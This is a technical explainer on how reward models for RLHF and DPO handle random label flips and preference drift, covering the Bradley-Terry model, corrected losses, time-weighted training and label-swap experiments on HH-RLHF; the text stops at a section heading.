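# How well reward models withstand noisy and changing human preference data

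## Reward models, noisy labels and changing preferences

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives each answer from a language model a single score predicting how much people would like it. It learns from comparisons in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers use it because most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one.

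Labellers who compare answers misread them, get tired and disagree with one another. Over time, the company collecting the labels also rewrites its instructions, and the answers start coming from a newer model. Standard training nevertheless assumes that every label comes from one fixed distribution. How much this assumption harms the reward model depends on what went wrong with the labels, so it helps to start with where they come from.

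### How developers collect preference pairs

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test and had them rank several answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers gives six preference pairs, each consisting of two answers and a label for the one the person preferred. The reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors.

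Other teams show two answers and ask how much better one is. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that had no option for a tie. For training, even these ratings are reduced to one bit recording which answer was preferred, so a slight preference for A is treated the same as a strong one. Lambert also points out that the preferred answer may still be wrong, because the labeller only judged it better than the other.

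Collecting preference data takes weeks at least. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as weekly batches over about six weeks. The buyer and vendor use the first weeks to narrow down what they want, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the whole cycle by gathering new comparisons on the current best model and training a new reward model on them, though most of their own comparisons came from earlier, supervised models. The instructions, the annotators and their answers can therefore all change during the collection of even a modest data set.

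### From comparisons to scores

The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Give answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B). The model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score difference of 0 means a 50% chance that a person picks A, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, because the formula uses only score differences. In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Lambert calls the assumption "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

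To fit the scores, developers maximize the probability that the formula assigns to the labels they collected. Taking logarithms and flipping the sign gives a loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(m), where m = r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer).

The quantity m is the reward margin. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at +2 and 2.13 at −2. The gradient of the loss with respect to m has magnitude 1 − σ(m), so a pair has little effect on the model when the model already agrees with the label and a large effect when it confidently disagrees. This is sensible when the labels are right, but it means that a wrong label has the most effect when the model had ranked the pair correctly.

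If many people label the same pair and a share p of them choose A, the loss is lowest where r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p)). An 80% majority gives a difference of +1.39. In practice, the reward model is a language model with one extra layer that outputs a number at the end of the answer. When each pair has only one label, the model has to estimate p from similar pairs. Lambert notes that developers typically make only one pass through the data, because further passes cause overfitting.

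### What developers do with the scores

In reinforcement learning, the language model (the "policy") generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximize is

average score − β × KL(policy, starting model).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate.

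In best-of-n selection, the language model generates n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the reward model's highest score, without training the language model further. This also moves the output away from the starting model, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for n = 1,000.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began from the reinforcement learning objective above, whose best possible policy π has a known form: the starting model π₀, reweighted by e^(r/β). Solving that for the reward gives

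r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

for prompt x and answer y. The awkward term Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt and so drops out of the margin. What remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry loss, and the policy can learn from the preference pairs directly. Its own probabilities serve as the scores. The derivation assumes a static data set with a single preference rule behind it, so DPO has the same exposure to bad or outdated labels as an ordinary reward model, with one less stage at which to catch them.

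### Errors, hard pairs and honest disagreement

Label noise means labels that differ from the labeller's or the population's underlying preference. In the simplest kind, which *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) calls symmetric noise, every label is equally likely to flip. If 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B and 10% of labels flip, 74% of the recorded labels favour A, and the fitted difference between their scores falls from +1.39 to +1.05. The scores move closer together, but the answer most people prefer still scores higher as long as fewer than half the labels flip.

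Noise that depends on the item being labelled is worse. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which doctors misread more often than a clear one. The equivalent for a language model would be two long technical answers that the labeller can't check. If labellers guess at random, the model learns little about such pairs. If their errors are biased, for example because they choose the longer answer when they can't check the content, the model learns that bias, and more data of the same kind reinforces it. Statisticians often sort noise into "completely at random", "at random" and "not at random", following a scheme for missing data, though *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) cautions that the field has not settled on these categories.

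The Bradley-Terry model already accounts for some of what looks like error, because it predicts that people will split almost evenly on close pairs. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model as a stand-in for people and drew 300,000 labels from it by the Bradley-Terry formula. In 33.6% of the pairs, the label favored the answer with the lower score.

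Labels can also conflict because readers really disagree. Suppose one reader in five always prefers the terser answer B, and the rest always prefer A. None of their labels are mistakes, yet the fitted difference is +1.39, the same as if everyone preferred A and a fifth of the labels had been flipped at random. A model with one score per answer cannot represent the distinction between these two cases. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, lists "Is disagreement noise or signal?" among the open questions about preference data.

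The same person can also answer differently on different days. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair around 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. The researchers argue that models should be trained to follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue or inattention. That seems right in principle, but a choice between A and B doesn't record why someone's answer changed.

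### What can change while the data comes in

Data is nonstationary when the process that generates it changes over time. For preference pairs, this can happen in two ways. Preference drift is a change in which answer people prefer for the same pair, as when restaurant regulars who used to choose fried fish over grilled now choose grilled. Input shift is a change in the prompts or answers being compared while the preference rule stays the same, as when the restaurant stops serving fish and the same regulars, with the same tastes, now choose between two pasta dishes.

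Under pure input shift, the old labels remain true, but the reward model may have seen too few examples of the new kind to score them well. Preference drift makes some of the old labels false. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes et al., 2025) isolates drift by letting the reward depend on time while holding the distribution of prompts fixed. Real data collection rarely separates the two, because a new batch may bring both a new model's answers and new instructions.

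Either sort of change can be abrupt or gradual. A new rule against padded answers would cause an abrupt change, while slow turnover among the labellers would cause a gradual one. A regime is a stretch of data collected under roughly constant preferences, labellers, instructions and answer sources, and a change point is the moment when one regime gives way to another. Gradual drift is harder to detect because it has no clear change point.

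### Overfitting to a regime

Ordinary overfitting means that a model fits accidents of its particular sample. Testing it on fresh data from the same source reveals the problem. Overfitting to a regime is harder to detect because the model fits a regularity that was real, but held only while part of the data was collected. Suppose labellers are told to favour thoroughness for the first few weeks, so they consistently choose the longer answer. A reward model that learns "longer is better" from those weeks has made no statistical mistake, and it will do well on held-out pairs from the same weeks, but it will go wrong when the guidelines change.

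Suppose a data set contains many labels comparing the same two answers, A and B, collected before and after opinion reverses. In the first 60% of the data, 80% of people prefer A, but in the remaining 40% only 20% do.

| Data | Share of labels | People preferring A | Best-fitting r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early regime | 60% | 80% | +1.39 |
| Late regime | 40% | 20% | −1.39 |
| Pooled | 100% | 56% | +0.24 |

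The share of all labels that prefer A is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and log(0.56 / 0.44) is about +0.24. A reward model trained on all the labels therefore scores A slightly above B, even though four in five people now prefer B. Its average loss on current labels is 0.77. A model that gave both answers the same score would have a loss of 0.69, and the lowest possible loss is 0.50.

A routine check wouldn't catch this. If the developer holds out a random sample of the labels, the sample contains the same 60:40 mixture, and the model's pairwise accuracy (the share of held-out pairs in which it ranks the preferred answer higher) is 56%. No fixed ranking of A and B can do better on that mixture, so the two answers look closely matched, even though the model's accuracy on current labels alone is 20%.

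Without dates, a developer cannot tell this history from several others by looking at the labels. A population that has always split 56 to 44 would produce the same counts, as would one that has always preferred A by 80 to 20 but had 40% of its labels flipped at random. More generally, Son and colleagues write that changes over time "appear as label noise" in a method that assumes fixed preferences. But correcting for noise and correcting for change move the estimate in opposite directions. A developer who believes the labels were randomly flipped and corrects for this gets +1.39, while one who believes preferences reversed and discards the early data, or gives recent labels more weight, gets a value at or near −1.39.

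Real data sets contain more clues than this one pair. If the prompts or the style of the answers changed when the preferences did, a large network may learn the difference and fit the old and new preferences separately. Whether that helps depends on whether a new prompt resembles the older or the newer data.

### Why optimization makes a wrong score worse

A misranked pair counts as one error in an accuracy test, but optimizing against a reward model's scores seeks out whatever scores highest, including answers that score highly by mistake. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect using a large reward model in place of human judgement and smaller ones trained on its labels. As they optimized harder against a small model, the large model's score first rose and then fell. The labels had no random noise, so imperfect learning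 was enough to cause the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and related methods.

Random error in the scores may do limited harm here. Gao and colleagues consider a case where the learned score equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the true score and the noise have equal variance, half of any apparent gain is real, and harder selection still helps. When a preference has reversed, harder selection can make results worse. Best-of-n selection picks the highest-scoring answer however small the margin, so in the pair above, A's +0.24 lead is enough for it to win whenever it is drawn. If the language model produces A and B equally often, the share of current readers who get the answer they prefer falls from half with one draw to 35% with two and just over 20% with eight.

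## What theory says can be learned from noisy and drifting comparisons

Random label flips and changing preferences are both simple enough to analyse mathematically. With random flips, a developer needs more labels but can still recover the correct scores by collecting enough of them. Steady drift also limits how accurate any estimate can get, because older labels go out of date while new ones come in. Most of the theorems apply to scores that are weighted sums of fixed features, a much simpler setup than a language model, so they are a better guide to how errors grow and shrink than to how large the errors are.

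### What random flips do to the labels

Suppose that a share p of people prefer answer A to answer B, and that each label flips with probability e. A recorded vote for A is either a real vote for A that survived, which has probability (1 − e)p, or a vote for B that flipped, which has probability e(1 − p). The observed share of votes for A is therefore

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½), so flips shrink every majority towards an even split by the same factor. If a quarter of the labels flip, a 60% majority looks like a 55% majority. A developer needs about 100 labels to put A's lead two standard errors above an even split at 60%, and about 400 at 55%. The number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 1.6 times as many as with no flips at e = 0.1, four times at 0.25, 25 times at 0.4 and 100 times at 0.45.

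Flipped labels shrink large score differences proportionally more than small ones. Since q can't exceed 1 − e, the fitted difference between two scores can't exceed log((1 − e)/e), which is 2.20 when 10% of labels flip. At that rate, a true difference of 0.41 falls to 0.32, while one of 4.60 falls to 2.11.

As a result, the score differences no longer add up. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's score is then 2.77 above C's, and 94% of people prefer A to C. After 10% of labels flip, the labels for A against B and for B against C each imply a difference of 1.05, so A should be 2.09 above C. But the labels that compare A with C directly imply a difference of 1.76. No set of scores fits all three differences, however many labels the developer collects.

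### Correcting the loss

A developer who knows e can undo this. Write ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) for the ordinary loss at reward margin m, so that ℓ(−m) is what the loss would have been with the opposite label. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose training on

corrected loss = [(1 − e) ℓ(m) − e ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2e).

To see why this works, take a pair whose correct label gives the margin m. The label survives with probability 1 − e and flips with probability e, so the average of the expression in square brackets is

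(1 − e)[(1 − e) ℓ(m) − e ℓ(−m)] + e[(1 − e) ℓ(−m) − e ℓ(m)] = (1 − 2e) ℓ(m).

The ℓ(−m) terms cancel, and dividing by 1 − 2e leaves the loss on the correct label. Averaged over many noisy labels, the corrected loss therefore equals the loss clean labels would have given. Chowdhury and colleagues call the method robust DPO and show that the same correction applies to an ordinary reward model.

Label smoothing, a popular alternative, adds the loss for the opposite label instead of subtracting it: (1 − e) ℓ(m) + e ℓ(−m). This makes the model less confident in every label. If 80% of people prefer A and 10% of labels flip, the best-fitting differences are as follows.

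| Labels and loss | Best-fitting r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | +1.39 |
| Flipped labels, ordinary loss | +1.05 |
| Flipped labels, label smoothing with e = 0.1 | +0.81 |
| Flipped labels, corrected loss with e = 0.1 | +1.39 |

Flipped labels shrink the majority preference in the data, and label smoothing shrinks it further, so smoothing doesn't remove the bias the flips cause. It may still stop a model from memorizing individual wrong labels.

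Under the correction, a model flexible enough to fit every pair separately could push the loss towards minus infinity by inflating all its margins. Because ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, the corrected loss equals ℓ(m) − m × e/(1 − 2e). The extra term adds a constant pull on the margin towards the recorded label, whether that label is right or wrong. This pull is 0.5 at e = 0.25 and 2 at e = 0.4, whereas the pull of the ordinary loss never exceeds 1 and fades once the model agrees with the label. The pulls of right and wrong labels offset each other only when many pairs share the same features. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid the problem in their proofs by assuming that the scores are bounded.

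Under that assumption and a few others, they prove that the error in the learned parameters is at most of order

(1 / (1 − 2e)) × √(d/n),

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of preference pairs. Reaching a given accuracy therefore takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as it would with clean labels, just as in the counting argument above. The resulting guarantee on the quality of the policy is for log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a normalizing constant. This is roughly what a developer gets by training only the last layer of a language model. The compared answers must also vary in every feature that matters, since labels can't reveal the weight of a feature on which the two answers never differ. Where this coverage is poor, the guarantee includes an extra term that shrinks only as n^(−1/4).

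Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. They labelled the training pairs with a sentiment classifier, then flipped 40% of the labels. Reviews from robust DPO scored an average of 0.99 on the same classifier, against 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for DPO with label smoothing. When they trained a separate reward model and used reinforcement learning, the corrected loss scored 0.94, label smoothing 0.87 and the ordinary loss 0.78, so smoothing helped in that setup. By the formula, the 10,000 training pairs were worth about 400 clean ones. That is apparently enough to learn what a positive review looks like, but may not be for subtler judgements.

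### When the flip rate is unknown or varies

The researchers knew the flip rate in that test because they had flipped the labels themselves. The rate is hard to recover from real labels. If 74% of the labels for a pair favour A, the true score difference could be 1.05 with no flips, 1.39 with a flip rate of 10%, or 2.20 with a flip rate of 20%.

A wrong guess for e that stays below one half can't reverse the order of A and B, but it can badly distort the gap between them. A developer who assumes e = 0.3 would infer that 110% of people prefer A, so the corrected loss has no minimum and the gap grows without limit.

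Comparisons among three or more answers contain some information about e, because of the failure to add up described above. In the earlier example, the observed majority for A over C is 85%, while the other two pairs imply 89%. Detecting a gap that small takes several hundred labels per pair, and most data sets have only one label per pair. Using the gap to estimate e also assumes that the true preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, since otherwise the model's errors look like noise.

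Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing e by cross-validation. They tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on a set of human comparisons published by Anthropic, and 0.1 gave the best held-out accuracy. With that setting and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, against 46% for ordinary DPO. But held-out accuracy is a poor guide to the true noise rate, because it depends only on which answer scores higher, while e mostly affects by how much. Im and Li (2025) note in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* that other researchers estimate that more than 25% of the labels in the same data set are wrong.

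Correcting for flipped labels works less well when the flip rate varies by pair. Suppose there are equal numbers of easy pairs, where 5% of labels flip, and hard pairs, where 35% do, and that 80% of people prefer the better answer in both kinds. The true reward difference is then 1.39 for every pair. A developer who corrects all the labels using the average flip rate of 20% would estimate 2.94 for the easy pairs and 0.62 for the hard ones. Without correction, the estimates would be 1.21 and 0.36. The correction brings the scores closer to the true value on average, but it widens the gap between easy and hard pairs, so a language model trained on these scores could gain much more reward on the easy prompts.

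If labellers are wrong more than half the time on some kind of pair, no correction of this type can help, because the observed majority favours the wrong answer and a correction with any e below one half makes that majority bigger.

### How much noise ordinary training can absorb

Many developers train on noisy labels without correcting for them, and the models often turn out well. Im and Li offer an explanation. They study ordinary DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use a squared loss and a hinge loss in place of the logistic one. They measure how often the trained model ranks a new pair wrongly, which is a more forgiving test than how accurately training recovers the scores.

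Their theorem covers a simplified problem in which the language model represents each prompt as a vector of fixed length. One group of prompts clusters around one direction and calls for one answer, while the other group clusters around a different direction and calls for the opposite answer. Let k measure how tightly the prompts cluster, d the length of the list of numbers in each vector, and N the number of training pairs. If the two directions are far enough apart and training is short, then with high probability the share of new pairs that the model misranks is at most a constant times

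exp(−d k² / (5(2 + k))),

as long as the flip rate stays below a threshold of the form

½ − constant × ((2 + k)/k) × √(log N / N).

For d = 4,096, a typical size for a Llama model, the exponential is about 0.002 when k = 1/8 and vanishingly small when k = 1. The bound does not include the flip rate, so noise below the threshold does almost no harm. A lemma in the proof uses 1.5 as the constant in the threshold, which for k = 2 would allow a flip rate of 1% with 200 pairs, 32% with 2,000 and 41% with 10,000. The condition means that N must grow at least as fast as 1/(k²(1 − 2e)²), ignoring logarithms, so the same factor appears as in robust DPO. Close to e = ½, the bound no longer applies, and the expected error rate rises almost linearly to 50%.

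Im and Li checked this by training Llama-3.1-8B to judge statements expressing particular traits, with flip rates from 0 to 50%. Accuracy held up to a higher flip rate for a trait whose positive and negative examples were far apart in the model's representation (a distance of 18.3) than for one whose examples were close together (5.1). An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the examples more widely and was more robust to noise, while a smaller model did worse on both measures. Im and Li suggest that developers measure this separation before training and use a noise-corrected loss if it is small.

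That seems sensible, but the setting omits much of what makes preference data difficult. The answers were only a few words long, and in the theorem every prompt has a correct answer that unflipped labels would show. Real comparisons include many pairs on which readers split almost evenly.

Im and Li also analyse labels that become less reliable as two answers get closer in quality, and reach nearly the same result. They set the chance that the better answer wins at σ(Δ/ω), where Δ is the true score difference and a larger ω means more guessing. This kind of noise is relatively harmless for a Bradley-Terry model, because it divides every score by ω and leaves the ranking unchanged. For flip rates that vary from pair to pair, they expect their theorem to hold with the average rate, because the proof only needs to limit how many labels are wrong. This is plausible if the errors are scattered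 evenly, but limiting the number of wrong labels does not rule out a shared bias among them.

### A Bradley-Terry model that changes over time

To handle drift, Son and colleagues use a dynamic Bradley-Terry model, in which each answer's score depends on the date:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = σ(r(A, t) − r(B, t)).

The aim is to learn the scores at the present time T from labels collected at times 1 to T − 1. There may be too few recent labels to learn from on their own, so Son and colleagues keep all of them and give the older ones less weight:

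loss = sum over pairs of −γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(m).

γ is a number between 0 and 1. The most recent labels have weight 1, labels from one period earlier have weight γ, those before them γ², and so on. Setting γ to 1 is the same as ordinary training. The same weights work for a reward model and for DPO, and the method needs only a date on each label.

For the earlier pair, support for A falls from 80% to 20% after 60% of the labels. If the labels are spread evenly over 100 periods and γ = 0.95, the last 40 periods hold 88% of the total weight, and the fitted difference moves from +0.24 to −0.97. This has the same sign as the current value of −1.39 but is smaller in magnitude.

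Weighting helps with one kind of error and makes another worse. Code a label as 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B, and let m(t) be the true difference between A and B at time t. The gap between an old label and the current preference rate then splits into two parts:

label − σ(m(T)) = [label − σ(m(t))] + [σ(m(t)) − σ(m(T))].

The first bracket is random variation from who happened to answer. It averages out as labels accumulate, and Son and colleagues call its contribution the learning error. The second bracket is the change in the preference rate since time t, and it produces the tracking error. In the example it equals 0.6 for every early label, so having a million early labels instead of a thousand would not reduce it. A smaller γ reduces the tracking error by giving old labels less weight, but this leaves effectively fewer labels to average, which raises the learning error.

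### How far back to look

The simplest version of this trade-off uses the last w comparisons of a pair with equal weight and ignores the rest. Suppose each comparison has variance s² and the share of people preferring A drifts by δ from one comparison to the next. Averaging w labels gives a variance of s²/w. The labels are on average about w/2 comparisons old, so the estimate lags behind the truth by δw/2. The mean squared error is

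s²/w + (δw/2)².

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best window, w = (2s²/δ²)^(1/3). For s² = 0.25 (the variance of a vote on an evenly split pair) and δ = 0.001, this is about 79 comparisons.

| Window (comparisons) | Typical error from chance | Lag | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 points | 1.0 point | 11.2 points |
| 79 | 5.6 points | 4.0 points | 6.9 points |
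| 160 | 4.0 points | 8.0 points | 8.9 points |
| 300 | 2.9 points | 15.0 points | 15.3 points |

The best window is longer when labels are noisier and shorter when preferences drift faster. If a quarter of the labels also flip, correcting for the flips multiplies the variance by four, and the best window grows to 126. If preferences instead drift twice as fast, the best window shrinks to 50. A developer who treats drift as extra noise will therefore lengthen the window when they should shorten it.

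The best achievable error here is 6.9 percentage points, and it depends only on s² and δ. Collecting data for another year at the same rate does not reduce it, because by then the earlier labels are too old to use. Doubling the rate cuts the error to about 5.5 points, because preferences move less between comparisons. A real reward model has to estimate many weights instead of one share, so it needs more labels, including older ones.

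### What the regret bound guarantees

Son and colleagues carry out a similar analysis for log-linear policies with d features. They describe the total amount of drift by a variation budget B. If θ(t) is the list of feature weights that best fits people's preferences at time t, B is an upper limit on the total distance that θ travels between time 1 and time T. Nothing else about the path of θ matters. They then set

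γ = 1 − √(B / (dT))

and prove a bound on the regret, meaning the shortfall in average score, judged by current preferences, of the learned policy against the best one. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound is of order

d × B^(1/2) × n^(−1/4).

By their account, standard methods achieve a regret bound of order n^(−1/2) when preferences are fixed. Halving the bound then takes four times as much data, compared with 16 times as much when preferences drift.

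Besides log-linearity, the theorem assumes that the developer knows B in advance, that the starting model stays the same throughout, and that there is no input shift. Every period must also supply some data, within fixed upper and lower limits, and the answers must vary in all the features, as in robust DPO. Because the number of labels per period is capped, n can grow only if collection lasts longer. If preferences drift at a steady pace, B grows in proportion, and the bound rises with n instead of falling. This fits the window calculation, in which steady drift set a limit that more data couldn't lower.

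The formula for γ is easy to apply to their own synthetic test. There, a list of eight weights makes a quarter turn between periods 33 and 66 of 100, and stays still before and after. The list has length 2, so the distance travelled is 2 × π/2, or about 3.14. With d = 8 and T = 101,

γ = 1 − √(3.14 / 808) ≈ 0.94.

The effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted periods that would give the same precision, is about (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), or 31 periods. This is close to the 34 periods that had passed since the drift ended, so the formula works well here. The exact value of γ mattered little, since accuracy in this test stayed above 80% for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97.

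The formula seems harder to use on a real model. Nobody knows B for human preferences, and it is a distance between lists of weights, so there is no obvious way to guess it. In the synthetic test, a guess ten times too high would give γ = 0.80 and an effective sample of 9 periods, while a guess ten times too low would give γ = 0.98 and 76 periods, which reach well back into the old preferences. With 4,096 features and the same B and T, γ would be 0.997, and the oldest labels would still have three quarters of the weight of the newest. In their language model experiments, Son and colleagues set γ to 0.95 in most cases and otherwise calculated it from the known date of the change.

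The bound also cannot hold for every pattern of drift that the assumptions allow. Suppose preferences stay fixed while the developer collects data, then reverse just after the last label. The total movement is within a fixed budget, but the data look the same as if nothing had changed. No method could detect the reversal, and collecting more data before it would not help. Yet the bound falls towards zero as n grows, because the proof averages over periods. That step works when drift is spread evenly over time but not when it all comes at the end. The theorem is therefore a safer guide to gradual drift, or to a change that ended some time ago, than to a sudden, recent one.

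The difficulty comes partly from the method's origins. Son and colleagues adapted it from research on bandits, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees the result of each choice. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options at a time and only finds out which one won. Researchers in this field deal with change by using a sliding window, giving recent results more weight, or discarding all earlier results and restarting at intervals. They usually judge a learner by its total losses over all rounds, so a reversal near the end adds only a few bad rounds. The learner can also compare A with B again whenever it suspects a change. A reward model trained once on a fixed data set can't repeat comparisons, and it applies the outdated preferences to every user who arrives after the reversal.

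### Which period's preferences to serve

All of this assumes that the right target is what people prefer now. That is a value judgement, which statistics can't settle. Ordinary training also involves a value judgement, because it favours whichever period produced the most labels.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) sets out several possible goals for a system whose users' preferences change. Son and colleagues place their method between two of these, the "privileged reward" and the "initial reward". The method treats the preferences of one moment, the present, as the ones that count, which makes them a privileged reward. But after the model is deployed, its users' preferences change and the model's do not, so it follows their past preferences, which corresponds to an initial reward.

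Whether to give the latest labels more weight depends on why they differ from the earlier ones. If the developer rewrote the instructions to stop rewarding padded answers, only the new labels reflect what it now wants. If people learned that a medical treatment they used to favour is dangerous, the new labels are better informed. But if the vendor simply replaced half of its labellers, there is no reason to prefer the newcomers' tastes to those of the people who left. And if users have come to like flattery because an earlier version of the model kept flattering them, giving the newest labels the most weight would reinforce a preference that the developer may regret having created.

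The weighted loss treats all four cases alike because it depends only on the date. A developer who decides that some other period should count most can still use it. Son and colleagues point out that the weights could peak at any chosen moment and decrease for labels further before or after it.

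## Experiments that corrupt preference labels on purpose

The theory so far predicts that random label flips shrink the gaps between scores well before they change which answer scores higher. Researchers can test this by swapping a known share of the labels in a real data set and training reward models on the result. They can also use this method to test remedies, because they know which labels they changed. Its weakness is that artificial errors tend to be simpler than the ones labellers make.

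### Swapping labels in a public data set

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human comparisons, which Chowdhury and colleagues also used. It has 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. Wu swapped the labels on 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the training pairs, chosen at random, and left the test labels unchanged. At 50%, the labels carry no information about what people preferred. Wu trained two networks, DeBERTa-v3-base with 86 million parameters and Gemma-2-2B with 2 billion, for one pass through the data each, and repeated every run with five random seeds for the small network and three for the large one.

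The small model's pairwise accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% of the labels swapped. The table shows how far accuracy fell and how many unswapped pairs would hold as much information as the partly swapped data, according to the (1 − 2e)² rule from the previous section.

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Equivalent number of unswapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 103,000 |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 58,000 |
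| 30% | 4.5 points | 26,000 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 0 |

The average reward margin on the test pairs fell much faster. Wu fitted a declining S-shaped curve to it and estimated that swapping 16.3% of labels halves the small model's margin, compared with 32.6% for the large model.

### Why the margin falls before the accuracy does

In the earlier example, where 80% of people prefer answer A, swapping 10% of the labels reduced the score difference from 1.39 to 1.05. Swapping 30% reduces it to 0.49, almost two thirds below its original value. But A still scores higher, and pairwise accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher.

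Accuracy does fall eventually, because a model trained on a limited number of pairs estimates each difference with some error, and that error can more easily reverse a smaller difference. The table suggests that the fall is so slow because a data set with 30% of its labels swapped is still equivalent to about 26,000 clean pairs, which is apparently enough to learn most of what the small model can learn from HH-RLHF.

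The estimate for the large model is harder to explain. Swapping a share e of the labels multiplies every majority by 1 − 2e and shrinks the fitted score difference by at least as much proportionally. If a model fits the labels exactly, its average margin must therefore halve by the time 25% of them are swapped. The small model's 16.3% is consistent with this, but the large model's 32.6% is not. The large model may not have reached its best fit after a single pass, or the curve may be imprecise because it is based on only five swap rates and three seeds. Wu takes the gap between the two models as a sign that larger models tolerate more noise, which may be true, but this result is weak evidence for it.

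A smaller margin is harmful when the errors in the scores don't shrink along with the differences between them. Halving every score, errors included, doesn't change which response best-of-n selects. In reinforcement learning, it has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty weight β, which the developer can undo.

Wu's results show signs of this. With 10% of labels swapped, the model ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from the clean model, even though accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. About 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Any two training runs would disagree on some pairs, so the swaps didn't cause all of these changes. But the share of pairs ranked differently rose to 20.4% with 30% of labels swapped and 43.7% with half swapped. Most of these changes don't show up in the accuracy figure because they cancel out.

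With 50% of the preference labels swapped, the share of test pairs that the models ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% to almost nothing, but the share they ranked wrongly with high confidence did not grow.

### Close pairs, clear pairs and length

Wu also swapped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Swapping the large-margin pairs left the reward signal mostly intact, and the small model ranked 23% of test pairs differently from the clean model. Swapping the small-margin pairs almost destroyed the signal in both networks, and the small model ranked 40% of test pairs differently, nearly as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random.

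If swapping labels does more damage on close pairs than on clear ones, that matters a great deal, because people are most likely to make mistakes on close pairs. But under the Bradley-Terry model, swapping the clear pairs should do far more damage. When 95% of people prefer A, swapping the labels turns an implied score difference of +2.94 into −2.94, whereas when 55% prefer A, it turns +0.20 into −0.20.

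Wu argues that models learn more from close pairs. This is true when the labels are correct, since a model that already ranks a clear pair correctly has little left to learn from it. But if the label on that clear pair is swapped, the pair produces close to the largest possible gradient. The network may have learned to recognize clear pairs by some common feature and applied the reversed rule only to them. That still wouldn't explain how swapping only the close pairs could wipe out the signal when the other 70% of labels, including all the clearest, were untouched. Wu doesn't specify how the margins used to sort the pairs were measured. The finding needs independent replication before anyone builds on it.

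Noisier labels also made the models rely more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10 or 20% swapped and 0.29 with 30% swapped. With half of the labels swapped it fell back to 0.15, but by then the scores had bunched up near zero. The rank correlation, which ignores the size of the scores, reached its highest value there, at 0.39. (Wu's main text compares this 0.39 with the 0.16 for clean labels, which exaggerates the rise because the two are different kinds of correlation.)

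The labels in that last case contained no information, so the preference for length presumably came from the pretrained network. Consistent scores are therefore not proof that a reward model trained on very noisy labels has learned something about quality.

### What the swaps do to best-of-n selection

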